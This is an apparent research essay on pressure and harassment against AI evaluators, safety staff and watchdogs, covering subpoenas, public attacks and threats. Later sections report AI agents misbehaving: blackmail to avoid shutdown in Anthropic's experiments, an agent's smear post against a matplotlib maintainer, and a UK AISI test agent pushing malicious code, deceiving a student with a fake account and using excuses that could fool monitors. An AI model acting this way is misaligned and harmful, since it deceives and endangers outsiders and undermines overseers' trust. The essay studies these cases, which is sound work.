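### The AI roles compared

In the table, "high" always means more exposed. The ratings are judgements about typical members of each group, and some individuals will be much more or less exposed.

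| Role | Public name | Costly decisions | Prominent accusers | Few colleagues | Weak backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government testers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Third-party evaluators | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Safety staff at AI companies | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Low against strangers, high against the employer |
| Contracted moderators and red-teamers | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
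| Watchdog groups | High | High | High | High | High |

The heads of government testing bodies are public figures, but most testers are not. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a stated power to stop a release. But the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has blocked models, so CAISI's findings could matter a lot to a developer. No prominent politician or executive seems to have singled out an individual tester yet. UK AISI has a large technical staff who can share the burden, though probably only a few of them can run any particular kind of test. Testers have the support of government lawyers, but politicians can turn against their own agencies, as CDC staff say happened to them. Open-records laws also let outsiders request testers' emails.

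Third-party evaluators put their names to their work and sometimes testify about it. Their reports can embarrass a company or complicate a release but not block it, so the stakes of their decisions are medium for now. Critics have begun to name individuals at METR, though no politician has pursued them as the House Judiciary Committee pursued disinformation researchers. METR is small, and its team at Anthropic is smaller still. It has raised enough money to pay for good lawyers, which most small nonprofits can't afford, but it has no university or ministry behind it and depends on companies for access.

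People can often identify safety staff at AI companies through papers and social media, although the company publishes the most sensitive reports under its own name. Safety staff can delay a product worth billions to their employer, so their decisions are the most costly of any role in the table. Outsiders who are angry with an AI company usually name its chief executive rather than its safety staff. AI companies are large, but few of their employees may understand a particular safety test. The last column has two ratings because a company's security team can protect a safety researcher from strangers but not from dismissal by the company.

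Moderators and red-teamers are mostly anonymous, handle one conversation or image at a time, and have many colleagues who do the same job. Prominent people have no reason to know their names. All of this protects them until a leak or a vengeful user identifies them, and then their only help may come from an outsourcing firm with little loyalty to them. Some of their decisions could also have serious consequences for a user, such as a police report about a flagged conversation.

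Watchdog groups rate high on every criterion. Their staff sign complaints and talk to reporters, they back laws and lawsuits that could cost companies large sums, and many have only a handful of employees and no parent institution. Executives and officials have also publicly attacked them. Watchdogs have faced the most formal pressure so far, which fits these ratings but only weakly supports the criteria, because anyone rating watchdogs today already knows what happened to them in 2025.

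### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had three full-time employees at the time.

Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop its conversion into a for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief that supported some of his arguments. Encode was also promoting SB 53, a bill before the California legislature that would require more openness from large AI companies and protect their whistleblowers.

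Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the subpoena's nine demands, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces along with both sides' statements. Five asked about links with Musk or, in two of them, also with Meta and another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. One concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three had no such limits:

- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with dates and amounts
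- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

Calvin says the last of these covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode objected and refused to hand over the messages, and he says OpenAI never replied. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

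The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas by October 2025, including the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Midas Project, a watchdog. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, received a subpoena at his door in Oklahoma. Johnston says that neither he nor his group had taken part in Musk's case. He says he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money, but complying in full would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and partner group the Midas Project had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide whether to allow that restructuring.

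Kwon said that several groups had joined or supported Musk's campaign without fully disclosing their funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind them. He described subpoenas as routine in litigation and said lawyers commonly ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He said the deputy was a part-time process server who had called ahead. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only suggested how to harmonise it with other rules. Calvin disputes this and says OpenAI asked the governor to waive the bill's requirements for any company that does evaluation work with the federal government.

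Part of Kwon's case is sound. A company may reasonably ask whether the rival suing it is also funding its critics, and the demand for records of Musk's donations was a narrow way to find out. Encode had chosen to file a brief, so some questions were predictable. But the demand for everything about SB 53 was clearly disproportionate, because most of what Encode wrote about a state bill could have had nothing to do with Musk. OpenAI also had its own governance records, so Encode's could mainly have revealed what OpenAI's critics were saying and to whom.

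OpenAI's opening demand may well have been a bargaining position, as Kwon says. But a company with a large legal department can bargain with little effort, while Encode, with a staff of three, has to hire a lawyer or give up other work. If one employee spent a month on the response, Encode would lose a third of its staff time for that month. Unlike the climate campaigners who spent seven years in court over scientists' emails, OpenAI let the matter drop when the period for gathering evidence ended.

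The subpoenas could damage oversight most by discouraging sources who never received one. Watchdogs rely partly on messages from current and former employees. A former employee who learns that OpenAI has demanded such messages may stop sending them, even if the watchdog refuses to comply. Nobody has measured whether sources have stopped sharing information.

The subpoenaed groups don't seem to have been deterred. California's governor signed SB 53, Calvin and Johnston both went public, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had also received a subpoena, sued OpenAI a year later over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's own staff also criticized the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates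 with subpoenas*. Achiam agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His remark about his career suggests that even a senior employee could see criticizing the company as dangerous.

### The attack on METR's independence

METR has faced criticism in articles and social media posts, which burden it much less than a subpoena would. The most hostile is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published on 21 September by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. The group argues that AI safety is following the path of disinformation research, in which supposedly neutral experts used alarm, government ties and friendly companies to make themselves overseers of other people's speech.

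The group describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publish alarming results, and philanthropists pay for journalism about the danger. It argues that the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators with more power. It adds that some investors in the AI companies also support the organisations that assess those companies. It objects in particular to placing evaluators inside AI companies, because whoever defines "safe" could influence what AI systems say and who may use them.

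The concern about incentives is reasonable, because an organisation that finds nothing alarming may have trouble raising money, even if its staff are honest. But people would also find alarming results and want more testing if the dangers were real, so someone has to check the results to tell which explanation is right. Agents did break into Hugging Face, and that incident is serious without any exaggeration by METR.

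The evidence about METR itself is weaker. In its summary, the Foundation objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. An opinion on immigration has no obvious bearing on whether a model can disable a monitor, and the link to RAND doesn't show that federal money changed any finding. The Foundation's main example of someone who moved from speech governance to AI is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested alternatives to banning Donald Trump from Facebook, such as delaying Trump's posts for seven days, and in 2023 he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on grants for public participation in setting AI rules. His career is relevant to a debate about who influences AI companies' rules on speech, but it isn't evidence about METR's tests.

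A better criticism concerns the Hugging Face investigation. Curi reports that one of its lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. The criticism passes the test of legitimate scrutiny, even though it involves someone's marriage, because it concerns a possible conflict of interest and anyone can check the date he joined. METR's answer is relevant but incomplete, because board appointments take time to arrange. It would help to know when OpenAI first approached Christiano and whether the investigator knew.

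METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, which addresses the charge of direct payment but not the Foundation's point about donors who have invested in the labs. METR could settle most of the dispute by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies. If critics then stopped asking, or moved on to arguing about whether the holdings matter, they would have accepted the answer.

None of this criticism amounts to targeted harassment. It contains no threats or invitations to contact anyone at home, and most of the specific charges can be checked. But it resembles an early stage of what happened to disinformation researchers, whose critics also began by publishing material about their ties to government and technology companies. Congressional demands, lawsuits and threats followed. The same could happen to METR, but one similar case is weak evidence that it will.

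### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a broader accusation in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Roytburg (2025) explains in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that the money comes largely from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication scholar who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their funding to a few rich people. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

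The funding claim can be checked, and it concerns a real concentration of money. If most organisations in a field depend on one donor, they may all hesitate to contradict it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum see risks in AI.

Sacks's claim about the effect of the donations on public opinion is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, so donations are only one of many possible explanations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donations had shaped public opinion,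 the public would probably share the donors' main fear.

The accusation targeted a whole movement and its donors, so by Penney's account of chilling effects it should frighten individual testers less than a personal threat would. It could still reduce the testers' credibility with people who trust the administration, and it came from someone with influence over federal AI policy.

### Threats from people who want to stop AI

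Violence over AI has mostly come from opponents of its development. In November 2025 Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, said that one of its founders, Sam Kirchner, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds. According to the group, he had also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared that he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. The group expelled him and warned the police and the companies.

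On 21 November members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day and told employees to remove their badges when they left and avoid wearing its logo. Callers had told police that Kirchner threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Fortune (2026) reports that he was still missing the following April.

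Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, argues that predictions of imminent extinction help to radicalise vulnerable people. She quotes Kirchner as saying that letting OpenAI continue was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on earth. The other founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote in 2024 that if AI developers were treated with precaution proportionate to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". These quotations make the link plausible for these two men, but they aren't evidence of how often such beliefs lead to threats. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

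Federal prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the Department of Justice's complaint, he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. He faces federal charges concerning explosives and an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He also faces a charge of attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

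The complaint says he was carrying a document that set out his views on AI and listed other AI executives. He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer described him as a vulnerable young man with autism and a history of mental illness, and accused prosecutors of inflating "a vandalism case" to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Two days after the fire attack, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car, but Fortune (2026) says it is unclear whether they were targeting him.

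Employees have received threats too. Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian article drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says San Francisco police responded several times in the months before July to threats against staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Some came from people who had applied for jobs there, sometimes under false names. On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's headquarters, handed over an envelope for an executive and said the executive was at risk of being killed. He claimed to be giving a warning, and police made no arrest.

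Liferaft, a company that monitors the internet for corporate clients, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. But Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and the attack on Altman's home midway through the period probably set off a burst of angry posts. The count also doesn't measure how many ordinary employees received threats.

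### Which victims did oversight work

Altman runs an AI company rather than overseeing one. The document Moreno-Gama allegedly carried named executives, and the man with the envelope asked for an executive. No public report seems to describe a threat of violence against an AI evaluator because of a finding. This is evidence against the premise that AI overseers face the same danger as election officials, since the most violent hostility so far hasn't targeted the people who test models.

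It may not continue to do so. Many of the threats are against a whole company, including its safety team. Anthropic told police that a user of its chatbot Claude "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", Common Dreams reports. The man later told a newspaper that he was joking. If someone carried out such a threat now, METR's six embedded evaluators could be among the victims.

Some opponents of AI also see safety work as collaboration. Stop AI's account called Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety forum LessWrong, a "pro-extinction murderer", and swore at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks. Evaluators who work with AI companies could therefore attract abuse both from people who think they obstruct AI and from people who think they help build it.

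Company staff are far better protected than most people in the older occupations were. Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, says that Anthropic tracks people whose behaviour worries it, reports threats to police across the country and advertised for an intelligence specialist at up to $230,000 a year. He objects that the job includes investigating "activism" and that the company wants to predict incidents, which could make peaceful protesters suspects. This matters for oversight because some protesters are also watchdogs, and a company that collects information on its critics for security could also use it against them, though Boguslaw doesn't show that Anthropic has done so.

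Of the victims, only the watchdogs clearly did oversight work, and they faced legal demands. People were behind all the incidents described here, though AI agents have also begun to pressure people.

### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

Evaluators' decisions will soon have more serious consequences. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving outsiders more access to their models and staff, and Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

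In the bribe-and-threat model, a group applies pressure only if the favour it wants is worth more than the pressure costs. For a company that would lose $5 million in business from a bad report, a $2 million lawsuit against the evaluator would make sense only if it raised the chance of a favourable report by at least 40 percentage points. If the report could delay a release and cost $100 million, two points would be enough. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might try to frighten an evaluator, even with little chance of success, once the evaluator's findings have serious consequences. Investors, customers and governments that depend on the AI model would have similar reasons to object.

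Embedding evaluators in a company exposes them to pressure from the company and its staff. Embedded evaluators see more, and so have more to reveal, but they share an office with people whose product could be hurt by their findings. The company can end the arrangement, and an evaluator who expects to lose access may soften a report without being threatened. Outsiders will also find it easier to accuse an evaluator of being captured by the company if the evaluator uses a company laptop.

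AI evaluators are also exposed because they often have to rely on personal judgement about which tests matter. An angry company or politician can more easily blame them personally than a financial auditor, who can point to an accounting rule and say that it left no choice. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about how mature evaluation methods are and about the field's independence. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out critical matters, such as how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software.

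Compulsory audits could also make individual evaluators safer. They would create steady demand, which should draw in large firms with lawyers and many staff. Attacking one auditor achieves little if ten others can apply the same standard, and audits would continue after an attack because the law requires them. These benefits depend on having enough qualified auditors. If Illinois's requirement takes effect while only a few organisations can do the work, each will become a more valuable target than it is now.

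Competition for evaluation work gives people another motive to attack evaluators. Curi describes a race to become the trusted evaluator of AI systems while the White House leaves the choice largely to industry. METR's rivals would benefit if companies and officials doubted its independence. Some of their criticism may be right, so it should be checked rather than dismissed.

### Evidence that the danger is small

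Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, in the same month that critics were attacking its independence. This is only weak evidence that people with good alternatives still want to work at METR, because nobody knows how many others considered joining and decided against it. METR's successful fundraising doesn't settle the question either, since the commitments came before the September criticism.

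Evaluators' access to AI companies is more informative. The Foundation for Freedom Online argued against embedded evaluators in September, but by mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to have them. The criticism may have made some officials more suspicious, but it didn't keep evaluators out of either company.

High pay at AI companies ought to make their safety jobs easier to fill, even if some strangers are hostile, but it also gives staff more to lose if they displease their employer. In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept a concern to themselves in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Fear of an industry blacklist was a reason for 42 percent, and 40 percent feared losing shares in the company (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

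The 82 percent figure is less dramatic than the headline suggests, because the question covered worries about accuracy and capability as well as safety. Someone who didn't object to an inflated sales claim would count. The survey also covered AI workers in general, few of whom hold oversight roles. Still, the reasons respondents gave point to employers and the industry. This fits the view that AI staff have more to fear from their employers than from strangers, though the survey can't establish that unless it also included questions about strangers.

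### The missing survey

Nobody seems to have published a survey of harassment among AI evaluators, safety staff or watchdogs. Public reports are a poor substitute because a firebomb at a chief executive's house makes the news, while an evaluator who gets a frightening email may tell only a manager. The absence of reported threats against evaluators could therefore mean that evaluators receive few threats or that they keep them private.

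In October 2026, Lorenz and two colleagues asked people in AI safety to describe sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination in confidential calls (*Discrimination in AI safety*, 2026). They want funders to require minimum standards from the organisations they support. Their request mostly concerns the conduct of colleagues and employers, and it can't show how common such incidents are. But the responses may reveal another reason people leave, which a study of outside hostility would need to separate from threats by strangers.

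A good survey is easier in one respect because the field is small enough for researchers to invite everyone. Suppose 160 out of 200 evaluators answered and 32 of them had faced harassment. The true rate would be between 16 percent, if none of the other 40 had faced any, and 36 percent, if all of them had. This range is far narrower than the surveys of election officials allow. Researchers should ask separately about harassment by strangers, developers, officials and employers, and include people who left the field in the past few years.

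Small numbers also limit what any single organisation can learn from its own experience. A 35-person evaluator could go a year without threats even if the risk were not negligible. If each employee independently had an 8 percent chance of receiving a threat in a year, nearly three would be threatened in an average year, but there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.92^35) that nobody was.

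## Harassment carried out by AI systems

AI makes it easier for people who already want to harass someone to find an address and write messages. AI agents have also begun to pressure people without being told to, because those people stood in the way of a task. Police can look for a human harasser, but only the people who build or run an agent can change its behavior.

### Addresses, messages and fakes

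A chatbot with web access can find a stranger's home address in response to one question. This used to mean searching property records and sites that sell personal data, then working out which of several people with the same name was the right one. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism tested xAI's chatbot Grok on the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave current home addresses for at least ten of them.

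If the 33 people in the test were a random sample of similar people, the true rate could be from about 17 to 47 percent. xAI has also released newer models since the test. At the rate in the test, someone with the staff list of a 35-person evaluation organization could get about ten home addresses in minutes. Wrong answers are dangerous too, because they can send harassers to a stranger's home. Developers can train chatbots to refuse such questions, but data brokers can keep selling the addresses unless laws or removal requests stop them.

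AI also makes organised campaigns harder to recognise. In the 2009 campaign against the University of East Anglia's climate researchers, one sender revealed the use of a template by forgetting to delete an instruction from it. A language model can write 500 complaints that differ in wording, tone and supposed experience, so an employer or regulator can't easily tell whether they came from one person or 500. Writing them by hand would take one person about 42 hours, at five minutes each. A model can write them in minutes, but the recipient still needs more than eight hours to read them, at a minute each.

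Some existing protections work by making abuse tedious, and abusers could use AI to get around them. In the Reddit experiment with AppealMod, many abusive users gave up when asked for more information. They would have less reason to give up if an AI agent could supply it for them.

Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording of a person's speech, and there are many recordings of evaluators who give talks or testify to legislatures. A fake recording of an evaluator admitting to making up a result would damage the evaluator's credibility, and some people who heard it would never hear the denial. Fake sexual images could drive a researcher out of public work, even though they have no bearing on the researcher's findings.

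In the bribe-and-threat model, making threats easier to produce leads to more threats and discourages able people from doing the job. But the model assumes that people believe the threats. Once everyone knows that software can write 500 hostile emails, receiving them is weak evidence of how many people are angry, and the target may worry less. A message that includes the target's home address is frightening whether a person or software wrote it. Nobody seems to have measured how much these tools have increased harassment of overseers.

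### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known early evidence that AI agents might threaten people. Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs.

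The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. The models' behaviour also depended on whether they judged the situation to be real. In another version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs where its reasoning stated that the situation was real, and 6.5 percent where it stated that this was a test.

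Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never blackmailed anyone in such tests. But the newer model recognised much more often that it was being tested, and its training data may have included this famous scenario. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether it would blackmail a real executive.

### A volunteer who refused an agent's code

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice after he turned down its code. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small change meant to make the software faster. Willison (2026) reports that the agent was responding to an issue labelled as a good first task for new contributors. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh closed the request because the project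 had reserved the issue for humans. The agent replied with a link to its post.

Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, as he writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The post was about the character of the volunteer who had applied the rule, whereas an argument about whether software projects should accept code from machines would have been legitimate criticism.

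The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and denied commissioning the post or reading it before it appeared. If that is true, the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own initiative; otherwise, a person used AI to harass a volunteer. The operator has an obvious reason to blame the agent, and outsiders can't easily check the story because the operator is anonymous.

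Shambaugh could defend himself because many programmers read his blog. An employer looking up a less established developer might have found the post at the top of the search results.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a longer attempt to pressure people, in July 2026. The institute was testing whether seven models could break into simulated networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off, to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

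The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about a fifth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). However, the runs weren't fully independent, because agents in later runs found and used messages and accounts that one agent had left.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the worst run, faulty instructions had told the agent not to use the intended solution. The agent noticed that a machine in the simulated network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that it could get into the network by taking over a project there, and submitted a change containing malicious code. The project's maintainer had no connection with the test.

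Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent insisted that he was wrong and changed its code to look harmless. It also created a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to support the first and urge the maintainer to accept the change.

Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", according to Carrier Management (2026), which republished the story. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's own chatbot to help examine it. The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change.

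The agent made Demir think that two people had independently checked his claim and found it false. It didn't threaten anyone, so its conduct was closer to fraud than to a hate campaign. A human could have deceived him the same way with two accounts, but no one had asked the agent to deceive people.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour. The institute found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. SC Media reports that the institute suspended its staff's access to four models, including Mythos 5, which set back oversight because it couldn't test them during the suspension. The incident also gave critics a fair reason to question the institute's judgement, since it had allowed internet access without monitoring the agents as they worked.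 The institute admits that it should have reconsidered this sooner as models improved.

### What changed in the replays

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described how UK AISI had replayed the attack in a simulation. During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating, directly or indirectly, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it what it thought of the attack.

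With about four added statements of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In July UK AISI had given no such instruction, because it hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training.

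Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked often in conditions where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack on the grounds that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This makes supervision harder because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

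Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
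| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is not very reassuring, since it held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead.

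Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. Constantin reports that Anthropic, which calls the July incident "a serious failure of alignment", found the same in its own replays. But the newer models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether the newer models have become safer or only better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's score, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack targets it believed were real, because in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

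### Tests, real cases and harm

| Case | Setting | Who was affected | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail experiments, 2025 | Simulation | An invented executive | None |
| Grok address test, December 2025 | Journalists' test of a public chatbot | 33 real people | None known, but anyone could have asked the same questions |
| Matplotlib, February 2026 | Ordinary use | A volunteer maintainer | A public attack on his reputation |
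| UK AISI incident, July 2026 | Test with live internet access | A maintainer, a student and other outsiders | Lost time and self-doubt; the malicious code was rejected |
| UK AISI's replays, October 2026 | Simulation | Nobody | None |

The matplotlib case is the only one in which an agent pressured someone outside a test. UK AISI says there is no clear sign that agents in ordinary use, where the developers' filters are on, do what Mythos 5 did. But those filters screen for hacking, and an agent can publish an insulting blog post without hacking anything.

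Serious incidents also seem rare within Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems, and no others as severe. It looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that put pressure on a colleague inside the company. It also didn't cover customers' agents.

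None of the known targets was an AI evaluator. Shambaugh and the myNetwork maintainer were volunteers who decided whether to accept code, and Demir was a passer-by who gave a warning. The two volunteers were in a similar position to staff who approve an AI agent's actions in advance, because in both cases the agent can't finish its task until a person agrees. An evaluator who decides whether a model is safe enough to release is less exposed to this pressure, since the model usually can't identify the evaluator and has no task that depends on the verdict.

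An agent with a task also fits the bribe-and-threat model better than an online crowd does, because if it only needs its code accepted, it has no reason to keep harassing reviewers once they accept it. A tired volunteer with 40 other requests to review might well decide that one small change isn't worth arguing over.

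## Legal protections and their record

Criminal law works mainly against people who make threats. It can't deter an AI agent, although it may make the person running one more careful. Evaluators may also need protection from data brokers, from companies that sue their critics, and from their own employers, and different laws apply to each.

### Prosecuting threats

In the United States, anyone who sends a threat of bodily injury across state lines can get up to five years in prison. This law protects everyone, including AI evaluators. A separate federal offence covers doxxing, but it protects only certain people, including federal employees, and only if the person who publishes their address intends to threaten, intimidate or incite violence. It would protect a CAISI tester but not usually a METR employee.

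The First Amendment limits prosecutions for threats to "true threats", which the Supreme Court defined in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado had convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The court ruled that prosecutors must also prove that the sender was at least reckless, meaning he knew the recipient might well take his words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway.

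Under this standard, "I'm coming to your house tonight with a gun" is an easy case. "You'll hang for this" is harder, because the sender can say they were predicting what a court would do. "I hope somebody shoots you" is probably lawful. If 500 people each send an evaluator a message like the last one, the evaluator may be terrified without any of them having committed this crime.

The record on election workers gives an idea of how many reports lead to charges. The Justice Department launched its Election Threats Task Force in 2021 and asked the public to report threats to the FBI. In August 2022, the department said the task force had reviewed more than 1,000 hostile contacts, found that about 11 percent justified a federal criminal investigation, and charged four cases. That is about one case for every 250 contacts, or one for every 28 that justified an investigation. The ratio is low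 partly because much of what officials reported was abusive but lawful under the constitutional standard. The figures also cover only the task force's first year, and these cases are slow. In March 2024, a Massachusetts man was sentenced to three and a half years for a bomb threat he sent to Arizona's top election official in February 2021.

Federal enforcement has probably weakened since. In March 2025, Democratic senators asked the department what it planned to do with the task force, according to Route Fifty's *Democrats push Justice Department to keep Election Threats Task Force amid rollbacks* (2025). The department doesn't seem to have announced the task force's closure, but it has cut much of the related work. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Cutting Back on State Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that officials ended a central election command post and mandatory election-law training for prosecutors,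 and restricted state officials' access to threat briefings. beSpacific's *DOJ Hasn’t Taken Its Usual Steps to Protect 2026 Election*, which reposts reporting by the news site NOTUS, adds that the department deleted a 281-page guide to prosecuting election offences and fired most of the lawyers in its Public Integrity Section. ProPublica reports that the FBI also disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force, a separate body that dealt with foreign interference.

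The law on threats hasn't changed since 2021, so election workers have the same rights as they did then, but federal prosecutors are probably less likely to act on their complaints. AI evaluators have never had a specialised unit to report threats to.

### Keeping home addresses private

In July 2020 a lawyer with a grievance killed Daniel, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at her home in New Jersey. He had found her address on people-search websites. The state responded with Daniel's Law. According to Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026), the law lets police, judges, prosecutors and their immediate families tell private businesses not to disclose their home addresses or unpublished telephone numbers.

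A business has ten days to comply with a request. In August 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that officials who sue a data broker for missing the deadline do not have to show that it was negligent or reckless, Holland & Knight (2026) reports. The law sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, so a broker that overlooked requests from 20,000 people could owe $20 million. That gives brokers a strong reason to comply, but it could also ruin a small publisher that overlooked some emailed requests.

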